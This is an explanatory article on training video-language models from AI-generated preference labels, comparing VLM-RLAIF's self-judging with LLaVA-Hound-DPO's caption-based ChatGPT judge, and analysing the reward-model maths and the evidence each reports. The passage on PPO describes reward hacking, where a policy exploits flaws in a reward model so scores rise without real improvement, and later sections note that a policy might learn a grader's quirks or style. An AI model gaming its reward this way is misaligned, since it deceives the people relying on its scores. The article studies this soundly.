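# Using a video-language model to judge its own answers when training a reward model

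## Background: preference labels, reward models and AI feedback for video answers

A video-language model joins a language model to a visual encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers) so that it can answer questions about a video. Developers usually train one in two stages. First they fine-tune it on example questions and answers. Then a judge compares two of the model's answers to the same question and marks the better one, and further training makes answers like the marked ones more likely. In early work the judges were people. In 2022 researchers began using language models as judges, and in 2024 a group working on video used the same model that had written the answers. This is cheap and fast, but it looks circular, because a model that misunderstood a video when it answered may well misunderstand it again when it judges.

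### One question, two answers

*Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a video model with a typical design. The system takes 50 evenly spaced frames from a video. CLIP, a visual encoder made for still images, converts the frames into lists of numbers, and two small layers convert those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted frames followed by the question, and writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

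Developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a video-language model to answer sensibly. They collect videos with questions and good answers, then adjust the model's weights so that each next token of the good answer becomes more probable. The resulting SFT model has learned only by imitation and has not yet been trained on wrong answers labeled as wrong.

The examples the model imitates are also scarce and sometimes wrong. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that the image model LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues, while one text-only collection holds more than 100 million examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA dialogues from captions and object positions without seeing the pictures, so some dialogues describe things that are not in them. Video adds another difficulty because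 an encoder made for still images captures the order of events poorly.

Ahn and colleagues illustrate the result with a short clip and a request to describe the event in it. In answer A, someone is wrapping a chocolate box in money, and the ribbon suggests a gift. In answer B, a person with only their hands visible is stacking money, and the ribbon again suggests a gift. Answer A is grounded, meaning that the video supports its claims. Answer B is not grounded because it gets the central event wrong, although the rest, including the money and the ribbon, is correct. B reads as well as A, so someone with only the two texts would have little basis for choosing between them.

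### From a label to a score

A preference pair consists of two answers and a label marking which one is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that getting people to compare two answers is often easier than getting an expert to write a good one.

The usual way to use such pairs is the one described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT. To make a reward model, they took an SFT model, removed the final layer that predicts the next token, and had the network output a single score instead. The reward model reads a question and an answer (and, in the video case, the video), and is trained to score the better answer in each pair higher than the worse one.

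The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then minimises, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

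In Ahn and colleagues' illustration, the chocolate-box answer scores 0.8 and the money-stacking answer 0.3. The gap is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the reward model gives a 62% chance that a labeller would pick the chocolate-box answer. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the scores were equal, it would be 0.69. If the gap were 3, it would be about 0.05, leaving little for training to correct on this pair.

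This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 100.8 and 100.3 would give the same loss, so a single score means nothing on its own. The formula includes the label but no term for what the video shows. If the labeller had marked B as the better answer, the same two scores would give a loss of 0.97, and training would push the money-stacking answer's score above the correct one's.

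The reward model learns whatever predicts the labels across thousands of such pairs. Ideally this is grounding, but it can also be something easier to detect, such as length or a confident tone, if the labellers favoured answers that had it.

### From a score to a better model

The reward model helps train the policy, which is the answering model while it learns to earn higher scores. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a video and a question and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy in small steps, raising the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowering the probability of those that scored worse. A reward model is useful because, once trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs, it can score any number of new answers without anyone labelling them.

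It is also where things can go wrong, since the policy will exploit any fault in the scores. Researchers call this reward hacking: the score keeps rising while the answers, as people would judge them, do not improve. The standard safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. For each answer, training subtracts from the score

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the SFT model)

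with β setting how strict the penalty is. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the policy has become eight times as likely as the SFT model to give the chocolate-box answer. The penalty is 0.1 × log 8, about 0.21, and the answer's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.59. Averaged over answers, this quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and papers speak of a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the main reason for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it saw in training, and the penalty keeps the policy in that neighbourhood. The penalty does nothing about errors inside the neighbourhood. If the reward model prefers money-stacking answers there, the policy can learn to give them without drifting far at all.

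Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that does best under the KL penalty multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, this means that the reward of an answer equals β times the log of the probability ratio above, plus a term that depends only on the question. Two answers in a pair share their question, so that term cancels when one subtracts the scores. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy and the SFT model:

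loss = −log σ(β log ratio(chosen) − β log ratio(rejected)).

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy later gives answer A twice as often as the SFT model did and answer B half as often, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and several later video systems use it. It still depends on labels as much as PPO does, and a wrong label affects the policy directly instead of through a reward model.

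### Replacing the human labeller

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, were the first to let a model supply the labels on a large scale. They wanted to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests without becoming evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. First, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model was asked, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better fitted a written principle drawn from a list of roughly ten. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), then applied reinforcement learning as usual. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

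Bai and colleagues replaced only some of the human labels, keeping those for helpfulness and mixing them with the AI labels. They also wrote that AI supervision requires the supervisor's ability to keep pace with that of the model it supervises.

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels directly with human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small language models at Google on summarisation and dialogue, once with human labels and once with labels from a much larger model. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, which explained part of their advantage. After correcting for length, the figures were 59% and 61%. AI feedback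 did better on harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of its answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback.

They then tested a smaller judge, the same size as the policy, which is the experiment most relevant to self-judging. Judge accuracy on summarisation, the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with people, was 62.7% for this model, where guessing would give 50%. The large judge scored 78.0%, about the rate at which human labellers agreed with one another. The small judge also had a strong position bias: when the researchers swapped the two answers, it still chose the same position in 56% of pairs. To offset this, they averaged its verdicts over both orders. Human raters still preferred the policy trained on the small judge's labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% after the length correction.

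In a further test on helpful dialogue, exactly the same model served as judge and starting policy. It scored answers from 1 to 10, and these scores were used directly as rewards. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time, so a model can improve by training on its own scores, at least in text.

AI labels also appeal because they cost less than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 per AI label against $0.67 per human label, at 2023 prices. For models that take images as input, the most often cited figure comes from LLaVA-RLHF. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for its 10,000 human preferences on conversations about images, or 30 cents each. Comparing answers about a video takes longer than comparing answers about an image, because the labeller has to watch the video, perhaps more than once if the question is about what happened first. Ahn and colleagues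 gave the cost of annotation as their reason for using AI feedback, and had their SFT model label 40,000 pairs of its own answers.

### What a self-judge would have to get right

LLaVA-RLHF also shows that a reward model can be weak even when its labels are very good. Its human labellers saw the images and were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image does not support), considering helpfulness only in a tie. But Sun and colleagues started the reward model from their SFT model, and in preliminary runs it was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. They attributed this to the poor match between vision and language that it had inherited. To compensate, they gave the reward model extra text, such as five existing captions for each image, and penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with a known answer. If a model with this weakness also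 writes the labels, the weakness already affects the preference data before the reward model is trained, and no human has judged the pairs.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, called it uncertain how well an SFT model would work as a judge, particularly for checking facts against the video. A model that misreads a video when answering may still be able to correct the error when judging. Because it samples answers with some randomness, it may write "stacking money" on one draw even though it rates the chocolate box as more likely overall, and it could then pick the right answer when given both side by side. But this requires that information about the box reached the language model. If the encoder lost it, judging is no easier than answering, and the judge will probably choose the answer that matches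 its own mistake. The text experiments cannot settle whether a model can correct its misreadings of video, because the judge in those experiments received the whole source as text.

Some error in preference labels is normal. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and their labels were still used to train InstructGPT. The kind of error may affect what a reward model learns more than the amount does. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Noise here means random errors, which partly cancel out over a large set of pairs. Bias means systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of question, so a reward model can learn them as if they were a rule. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from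 Human Feedback* (2026) also treats the effect of the judge's bias on later training as a key question for RLAIF.

A judge's accuracy alone does not show how useful a reward model trained on its labels will be. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on labels from the same judge under two different prompts, one giving 76.1% accuracy and the other 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, a large effect for a difference of about two points. But the reward model trained on the less accurate labels agreed with held-out human preferences more often, 77.9% of the time compared with 74.2%. With only two policies, this could be a quirk of one experiment. Lee and colleagues concluded that finding out how useful a reward model is ultimately requires training a policy on it and having people rate the answers.

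## VLM-RLAIF: a video model labels 40,000 pairs of its own answers

Ahn and colleagues carried out half of that test for video. They trained a reward model on a video model's judgments of its own answers and used the reward model to train a policy, but a language model, not people, graded many of the results. They introduced their system, VLM-RLAIF, in February 2024 and presented it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They used the same family of models for judging and for nearly every other job in the system.

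### Training the model that would become the judge

The SFT model started from LLaVA, which joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, an openly available language model. To adapt it to video, Ahn and colleagues added the two conversion layers for the frames and used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the language model's original weights unchanged.

Ahn and colleagues used about 327,000 examples. About 80,000 came from existing collections of video instructions, and 67,000 from question-answering datasets that people had labelled. They built the other 180,000 from Video Localized Narratives, a dataset with written descriptions of what each person, animal or object in a video looks like and does. They gave these descriptions to ChatGPT and had it write five questions and answers for each video. Their instructions to ChatGPT include a worked example in which a baby girl throws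 an egg at a man sitting on a mat, with questions such as who threw the egg, where it hit him and which side of the screen the girl is on.

This stage matters to the question of circularity because training a model on its own judgments adds no new facts about any video. The judge's ability to match frames to words comes from this stage or from LLaVA's earlier training on images, and much of that training data originated with people who described or labelled what they saw.

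Ahn and colleagues also sorted the examples by difficulty, treating longer answers as harder. The model trained first on 214,000 examples with shorter answers, then on 113,000 with longer ones. On a test of written answers about videos, the model scored 2.32 out of 5 for correctness when trained on the existing video instructions alone. Adding the new data raised the score to 2.43, and training in order of difficulty raised it to 2.79, so the order made a bigger difference than the extra data. Ending the training on long answers may also make the model tend to write long answers, which would matter later if the judge or the grader favoured length.

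### How a pair got its label

For the preference data, Ahn and colleagues reused the videos and questions from one of the existing instruction collections. They prompted the SFT model with a one-line description of an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and had it write two answers to each question, which produced 40,000 pairs.

Ahn and colleagues also cut each video into clips of up to 20 frames, had the SFT model caption each clip, and joined the captions in order into a single paragraph. The best version of the system used three clips per video. They added the captions because the still-image encoder captures the order of events poorly, so a judge working from the frames alone could miss the details that separate a good answer from a bad one. The ordered captions give the judge some of that sequence in words.

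The judge then received the video, the question, both answers and the captions. It was instructed to consider the video and captions together, pick the "most preferred (least wrong)" answer, and write its choice followed by a short explanation.

The phrase "least wrong" is realistic, because both answers often contain mistakes. But the label is the same whether the winner is fully correct or only a little better than the loser. If one answer gets the colour of a shirt wrong and the other gets the whole event wrong, the first wins, and the reward model learns to score it higher despite the wrong colour.

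The judge writes its choice before its explanation, so the explanation cannot change the choice. The captions are the only text in which the model describes the video before it chooses. The reward model learned only from the choices, not the explanations.

The instruction collection includes an example answer to each question, but the judge's prompt leaves it out. The judge may still have benefited from these answers, because its fine-tuning drew on the same collection. If so, some of its verdicts reflect memorised example answers, and it could be less accurate on questions it wasn't trained on. Ahn and colleagues also don't describe judging each pair again with the answers in reverse order, as Lee and colleagues did to counter position bias.

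### From verdicts to a new policy

The reward model began as a copy of the 13-billion-parameter (13B) SFT model. It read a question about a video and one answer, followed by a statement that the answer should be accurate, helpful, natural in its language and concise. The prompt ended with "the quality score of my last response is", and at that point the model output a number. It was trained on the 40,000 labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

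Unlike the judge's prompt, this one has no place for the captions, a difference that Ahn and colleagues do not discuss. The judge could read that a man picked up a bar and then put it down, but the reward model had to reach the same verdict from the encoded frames. If the encoder had lost the order of the two events, the reward model could not infer the label from the frames, and might instead rely on some feature of the wording that happened to correlate with the winning answers. Sun and colleagues' image reward model did receive captions.

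Finally, Ahn and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters (7B), making one pass through 100,000 examples from the same instruction collection. PPO also needs a second network to estimate how high an answer is likely to score, so that better-than-expected answers can be distinguished from worse ones. They initialized that network from the reward model. The whole project ran on eight graphics processors, a small number even by the standards of 2024.

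One family of models therefore held five roles:

| Role | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Video and question | Two answers |
| Captioner | A clip of up to 20 frames | A description of the clip |
| Judge | Video, question, both answers and the joined captions | A choice and an explanation |
| Starting point of the reward model | Video, question, one answer and a list of four qualities | A score |
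| Starting point of the policy | Video and question | An answer for the reward model to score |

All five roles depend on the same kind of encoder and the same training examples, so a gap in either can affect the answers, captions, verdicts and scores at once. However, the loop runs only once. Labelling finished before reinforcement learning began, and the improved policy was never used to label anything. Members of the same group later repeated the cycle for nine rounds, which gives errors more chance to build up.

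### The size of the model that did the labelling

Ahn and colleagues used a 7B policy and a 13B reward model, but they don't state which size of model acted as judge. They write that they used "the VLM-SFT" both as the foundation of the reward model and as the source of its labels, and they use that name for the SFT model at either size. Since the foundation was the 13B version, the most literal reading is that the 13B version also wrote the labels, but "the VLM-SFT" could just as well refer to the model family as a whole.

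SNUMPR trained an SFT model of the larger size and published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *vlm_sft_video_llava_13b*. Its three weight files total about 26.7 gigabytes, or a little over 13 billion parameters at two bytes each. The file listing doesn't show whether this model did the labelling.

How strictly the system can be called a self-judge depends on which model did the labelling. If it was the 7B model, the policy learned from the labels of an earlier version of itself; if it was the 13B model, the policy learned from a larger model trained on the same data in the same way. Ahn and colleagues published only one comparison of the two sizes, made before they added the new data and the two-stage order. The 13B model scored 65.8% on a set of short questions about video clips, against 66.9% for the 7B model, but its written answers were better, with a correctness score of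 2.64 against 2.32. As a labeller, the 13B model might catch some of the 7B model's mistakes, but it would probably share most of its weaknesses.

### A verdict on a weightlifting clip

Ahn and colleagues illustrate the judging with a weightlifting clip. The judge received a question, two answers and captions generated by its own model family. Only one answer, labelled B, was right about the clip. The judge chose B because the captions agreed with it, and explained its choice. The method worked as intended here because the two answers differed on something that a written description could settle.

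However, an error in the caption can lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Suppose the two answers disagree on whether the lifter lowers the bar or drops it. He lowers it, but the caption describes him dropping it. The judge then has written support for the wrong answer, and its only evidence for the right one is the frames, which reach it through the same kind of encoder the captioner used when it made the mistake. The judge could still overrule the caption, since its instructions were to weigh both, but Ahn and colleagues do not measure how often it did. If it follows the caption, the pair gets the wrong label, and the explanation may still sound convincing because it can cite the caption.

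The damage this does depends on whether the model makes an error occasionally or consistently. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caption always determines which answer the model prefers, and that each attempt to describe the clip is independent of the others. If the model describes the end of the lift correctly 80% of the time, its two answers disagree in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In those pairs, the caption supports the right answer 80% of the time, so training on the labels should make the model more reliable on such clips.

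Suppose there is another kind of lift that the model describes correctly only 30% of the time. The model's answers disagree in 42% of pairs, and the caption supports the wrong answer in 70% of those, so training strengthens the mistake. If one clip in ten is of this second kind, about 74% of the labels on disagreeing pairs are still correct overall. That average would look respectable, and no one could tell from it that most of the labels on the second kind of clip are wrong.

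A self-judge can therefore improve the answering model without any knowledge that the model lacks, because it can make the model more consistent in giving the answer it already gives most of the time. In the simplified case, it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time unless the caption is more accurate than the answers.

### Scores before and after

On every test in the table below, the SFT model did worse than the best of the other 7B models that Ahn and colleagues compared it with. After training on labels from its own model family, it did better than all of them. The first three tests use short questions about videos. In the retrieval tests, the model describes a video, and the figure shows how often the description leads to the right match at the first attempt. The last two tests measure action recognition. All figures are 2024 results, in per cent.

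| Test | SFT model | VLM-RLAIF | Best other 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 67.2 | 76.4 | 70.7 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 52.4 | 63.0 | 59.2 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 44.1 | 57.3 | 49.1 |
| MSVD retrieval | 26.7 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| MSRVTT retrieval | 13.1 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| UCF101 actions | 53.0 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| HMDB51 actions | 38.6 | 44.8 | 38.9 |

These gains are large for a training stage that used no new human labels. Much better video models exist now, so only the gap between the first two columns is still of interest.

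ChatGPT graded the three question-answering tests by checking each answer against a reference answer. Having a reference makes a grader harder to mislead, but it still has to decide whether a loosely worded answer counts as a match, and style or length can affect that decision. For the retrieval tests, Ahn and colleagues followed an earlier evaluation procedure and used CLIP instead of ChatGPT to compare the model's description of a video with a reference caption. The retrieval scores still rose by 9.4 and 7.9 points, so ChatGPT's grading is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. However, CLIP similarity is a coarse measure, and a description that puts the right events in the wrong order could still score well.

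The test of longer written answers is harder to interpret. It scores answers out of 5 on each of five criteria, and VLM-RLAIF came close to GPT-4V, OpenAI's much larger vision model at the time. GPT-4V led on correctness (3.85 to 3.63), detail (3.45 to 3.25) and the order of events (3.63 to 3.23). VLM-RLAIF led on grasp of context (4.00 to 3.84) and on consistency across rewordings of the same question (3.32 to 2.80). Ahn and colleagues describe the two models as on par. That may be true for this kind of question, or the test may not separate strong models from middling ones very well, in which case a half-point gain on it is less impressive than it looks. Another group later retested the model.

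Ahn and colleagues write that the 7B model trained on AI feedback far surpasses the 13B SFT model, and they take this as support for the whole approach. The published correctness scores are 3.63 and 2.64. This comparison deserves some caution because the 13B model was trained without the extra data or the two-stage order, which together raised the 7B model's score by 0.47. With the same gain, the 13B model would have scored about 3.1, and VLM-RLAIF would still be ahead, but by roughly half the margin.

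### What the captions and the reward model contributed

Ahn and colleagues also trained versions of the system with parts removed (an ablation study), and tested each one on the longer written answers.

| Version | Correctness | Detail | Context | Order of events | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model only | 2.79 | 2.82 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| AI feedback, no captions | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.74 | 2.78 | 3.14 |
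| AI feedback, one clip | 3.44 | 3.20 | 3.89 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| AI feedback, three clips | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

The second row is the purest case of self-judging, because the judge saw only the video, the question and the two answers. It accounts for 0.47 of the total 0.84 gain in correctness. Training on the model's preferences between its own answers therefore helped, at least by this measure, even when the judge had no other information.

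With one clip, the model describes the whole video once before it judges. Correctness rises by another 0.18, even though the model receives no outside information. This may be because the judge otherwise has to choose before writing anything, and the caption lets it work out what happens first. Language models also tend to handle a fact more reliably when it is stated in text than when it is somewhere in a long series of encoded frames.

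Cutting the video into three clips adds 0.19 more. The gain is largest for the order of events (0.26) and small for detail (0.05), while consistency falls by 0.04. This fits Ahn and colleagues' reason for using captions, since three captions in a row carry information about sequence that one overall caption may leave out. Describing a short clip is also easier than answering a question about the whole video, so the captions may be right in some cases where the answers are usually wrong. In those cases, the judge could correct errors that the model makes regularly, not just occasional ones. The scores are consistent with this but do not establish it, since Ahn and colleagues did not check the captions against the videos.

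The size of the reward model mattered less. With a 7B reward model in place of the 13B one, correctness fell from 3.63 to 3.47, and accuracy on the three question-answering tests fell to 75.1%, 61.0% and 56.1%. The smaller model still kept more than 80% of the gain over the SFT model on each test, so the improvement does not depend on using a larger model for scoring. It is unclear whether it depends on using a larger model for labelling, because the size of the judge is unknown.

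In the last ablation, Ahn and colleagues increased the number of labelled pairs from 10,000, the number that people had labelled for Sun and colleagues, to 40,000. The scores rose steadily on all five criteria, though the paper shows them only in a chart, without the values. More labels from the same judge can offset its random errors but not its systematic ones.

### The case for the method, and what nobody measured

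Ahn and colleagues' main argument for self-judging is scale. A model can produce any number of labels, while good training examples are scarce and human labels are expensive. At the price the image researchers paid, 40,000 human labels would have cost $12,000. The chart of rising scores supports the argument about scale well, up to the 40,000 pairs they tried.

Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the SFT model's direct analysis of a video may not give it a thorough understanding of scenes that are complex or ambiguous. The captions are meant to make up for this, but the same model generates them, a problem Ahn and colleagues do not address.

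The most important missing figure is the video judge's accuracy. Ahn and colleagues don't report it, with or without captions, although Lee and colleagues did for their text judges. The ablations show that captions led to a better policy. The obvious explanation is that captions improved the labels, but Ahn and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

It is also unclear how accurate the labels needed to be. No published comparison uses a reward model trained on human labels for the same pairs, labels from an unrelated model, or labels that favour the longer answer. Without such a comparison, the gain of 0.47 from bare self-judging has several possible explanations. The judge may have preferred grounded answers, or it may have preferred a style that ChatGPT rewards when it grades, in which case the policy learned the style. The retrieval results count against style as the full explanation,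 but they come from the complete system with captions, so they do not show how well the judge did without captions. Ahn and colleagues also do not give the average length of the answers before and after training, although length explained part of the gain in the text experiments. Their tables give one figure per setting with no margin of error, so the smallest differences, such as the loss of 0.04 in consistency, could be noise.

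Anyone could fill the largest of these gaps with fairly little work, because Ahn and colleagues list the preference data among the materials they have made public. If people watched the videos for 400 randomly chosen pairs and marked the better answer in each, they could estimate the judge's accuracy to within about five percentage points. Sorting the disagreements by type of question would then show whether the judge's errors look random or systematic, though it would take a larger sample to be confident about any one type.

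## LLaVA-Hound-DPO: a text-only judge reads captions written by a stronger model

In April 2024, two months after VLM-RLAIF appeared, Zhang and colleagues described a system that used other models to supply the evidence and judge the video model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote a caption for each video. ChatGPT, which could read text but not look at frames, used the caption to score the answers. The video model, LLaVA-Hound, only wrote the answers and learned from the resulting preference pairs.

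### A caption in place of the video

Zhang and colleagues collected 900,000 videos: 850,000 general clips and 50,000 clips of human activities. GPT-4V accepted images but not video, so they took ten evenly spaced frames from each video and asked GPT-4V for a detailed description of the events, the objects and where things were. A caption takes up about 140 tokens, compared with about 2,048 for an encoded video, so judging from captions takes much less compute than judging from frames.

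GPT-4V was a stronger model than LLaVA-Hound and had not written the answers, so its mistakes were less likely to match the answering model's than in VLM-RLAIF, where the captions came from the answering model's own family. But LLaVA-Hound was not fully independent of GPT-4V. Zhang and colleagues built their SFT model by training Video-LLaVA, an existing open model, on the same 900,000 captions and then on 240,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written from captions. LLaVA-Hound could therefore have picked up any habitual error in GPT-4V's descriptions before the judging began.

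For the version published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues had people check 75 captions against the videos. The annotators found 21 wrong details in 14 captions and 12 omissions in 8. Each caption contains many details, so most details were right. Some of the errors involve change over time, which ten still frames capture poorly. In one clip, a truck drives away from the camera, but the caption describes it as approaching. In another, a hockey team scores, but the caption gives only the score before the goal.

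### Six answers to each question

To make preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues had the SFT model answer 20,000 of the ChatGPT-written questions six times each, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. ChatGPT then scored the 120,000 answers one at a time. Given the question, the caption, the reference answer and the model's answer, it wrote a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. For example, one question was which symbol someone drew second on a sheet of paper. The model's answers included a pound sign, a yen sign and a dollar sign. According to the caption, the symbol was a yen sign, so ChatGPT scored the dollar-sign answer 2.

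A score of 3 or more counted as acceptable. For each question, Zhang and colleagues picked one acceptable answer at random as the better one and one answer below 3 as the worse one. A diagram in the published version shows the highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest, but the text describes a random choice. They dropped questions whose six answers were all acceptable or all below 3, and used the remaining pairs, about 17,000, for DPO. ISR-DPO, a later self-judging system, reused these pairs.

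This procedure avoids some weaknesses of the VLM-RLAIF judge. ChatGPT scored answers one at a time, which ruled out position bias, and it wrote its explanation before the score. A winning answer also had to be acceptable, not just less wrong than the other.

An outside caption can also correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. In the earlier weightlifting example, the model described one kind of lift correctly only 30% of the time. In six independent attempts, it would have an 88% chance of giving at least one right answer (1 − 0.7⁶). If GPT-4V's caption is correct, ChatGPT can use it to mark that answer as better than the wrong ones.

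The reference answer can't correct an error in the caption, because ChatGPT wrote it from the same caption. Suppose the caption wrongly describes the truck as approaching, and a question asks which way it is going. The reference answer would also be that it is approaching. The correct answer, that it is driving away, would contradict both the caption and the reference answer, so it would probably score below 3 and enter the training data as the worse answer.

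### Testing one model's verdicts against another's

Unlike Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues tested their judge. They sampled 200 videos from each of their three sources, with one question and two answers per video, one of which ChatGPT had preferred. GPT-4V then scored the answers using the video frames, without seeing the caption or the reference answer. A content filter removed some cases, leaving 490 videos.

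GPT-4V was more lenient, with an average score of 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. The correlation between their scores was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Excluding ties, the two models preferred the same answer in 73% of pairs, based on the 286 agreements and 107 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues later published. Those counts also imply 97 ties, about a fifth of the sample, in which GPT-4V presumably gave both answers the same score.

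The 73% agreement between ChatGPT and GPT-4V is limited evidence of either judge's accuracy, because they can agree when both are wrong. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each would be right about 84% of the time. If they were equally accurate but tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, with an error correlation of 0.4, each would be right only about 65% of the time. ChatGPT could also have been much more accurate than GPT-4V. If GPT-4V was right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, ChatGPT would have been right about 96% of the time.

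Tests on text suggest that shared errors are common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with reference labels. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was about 0.2 among smaller open models, which would put the accuracy in this example at 78%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and ChatGPT and GPT-4V are both from OpenAI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels.

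These experiments did not involve video, but the concern is more specific here because GPT-4V wrote the captions that ChatGPT relied on. If GPT-4V misread the truck's direction when writing the caption, it could easily misread it again when checking the answer, and the two models would agree on the wrong verdict. People who had watched the clip would also make mistakes, but theirs would be less likely to match GPT-4V's. An answer key written by people would have the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues had people check captions but did not report any human check of the preference labels.

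### What the labels cost and what they achieved

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of labelling at under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens. This seems too low for all 120,000 answers, since $20 would buy only about 111 tokens per answer, fewer than one caption contains. The figure may cover only the answers that ended up in pairs. Even at five times the price, labelling would have cost far less than the $3,000 that Sun and colleagues paid for 10,000 human preferences. Writing the 900,000 captions would cost more, about $3,800 before counting the frames, at the $30 per million tokens that Zhang and colleagues quote for GPT-4V. However, the captions also served as training data, and the judge needed only a small share of them.

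On three older question-answering tests, average accuracy rose from 62.65% for the SFT model to 70.75% after DPO, a gain of 8.1 points. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues add a fourth test, Next-QA, where the gain was 13.7 points.

LLaVA-Hound-DPO also scored higher than VLM-RLAIF on the two tests that both groups used, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, but it started from a stronger SFT model and gained less, an average of 8.2 points compared with 9.9. Its higher final scores are therefore no evidence for the outside judge. VLM-RLAIF's larger gain doesn't show that self-judging works better either, because the two systems also differ in number of pairs and training method.

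In a more informative comparison within the LLaVA-Hound experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO without a judge, always treating the reference answer as better than the model's own. Accuracy fell about 3 points below the SFT model's, so the gain did not come simply from running DPO with reference answers as the winners. One possible reason is that reference answers differ in style from the model's, and the policy can learn the style without learning to tell correct content from incorrect.

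### The same version of ChatGPT labels and grades

That comparison comes from a new benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built because the older tests accept one-word answers and contain some nonsensical questions. ChatGPT wrote the new questions and reference answers from GPT-4V captions. It then graded the models' answers with the captions as evidence, counting scores of 3 or more as correct. The same version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, had also labelled the training data. A policy could therefore score well by learning which answers this version scores highly, or by learning the mistakes in GPT-4V's captions, without understanding videos any better.

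The older tests provide a partial check because Zhang and colleagues graded them with three versions of ChatGPT. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on questions about videos from MSVD, MSRVTT and TGIF. The older tests and the new benchmark both use these three collections, but with different questions.

| Test | ChatGPT version | Video-LLaVA | SFT model | After DPO | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
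| Older tests | 0613 | 59.70 | 62.65 | 70.75 | 8.10 |
| Older tests | 1106 | 62.89 | 67.76 | 77.61 | 9.85 |
| Older tests | 0301, the labeller | 71.02 | 74.83 | 82.03 | 7.20 |
| New benchmark | 0301, the labeller | 34.40 | 63.65 | 71.98 | 8.33 |

On the older tests, the gain is smallest when the grader is version 0301, the labeller's version, partly because 0301 was the most lenient grader and left less room for improvement. If the policy had mainly learned that version's quirks, the gain should be largest there. Even as a share of the SFT model's errors, the reduction from DPO is not largest under 0301: it is 29%, compared with 22% under 0613 and 31% under 1106. The gain on the new benchmark is also close to the 8.1 points on the older tests. But all three graders are versions of ChatGPT, so this comparison would not reveal a preference they share.

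The larger discrepancy appears before DPO. The SFT model beat Video-LLaVA by about 3 points on the older tests under version 0613, but by 29 points on the new benchmark. Some of the extra lead may reflect a real difference in ability, since the new questions call for fuller answers, which Video-LLaVA may have been worse at giving. But the SFT model had also trained on questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote from GPT-4V captions, and Zhang and colleagues made the benchmark the same way.

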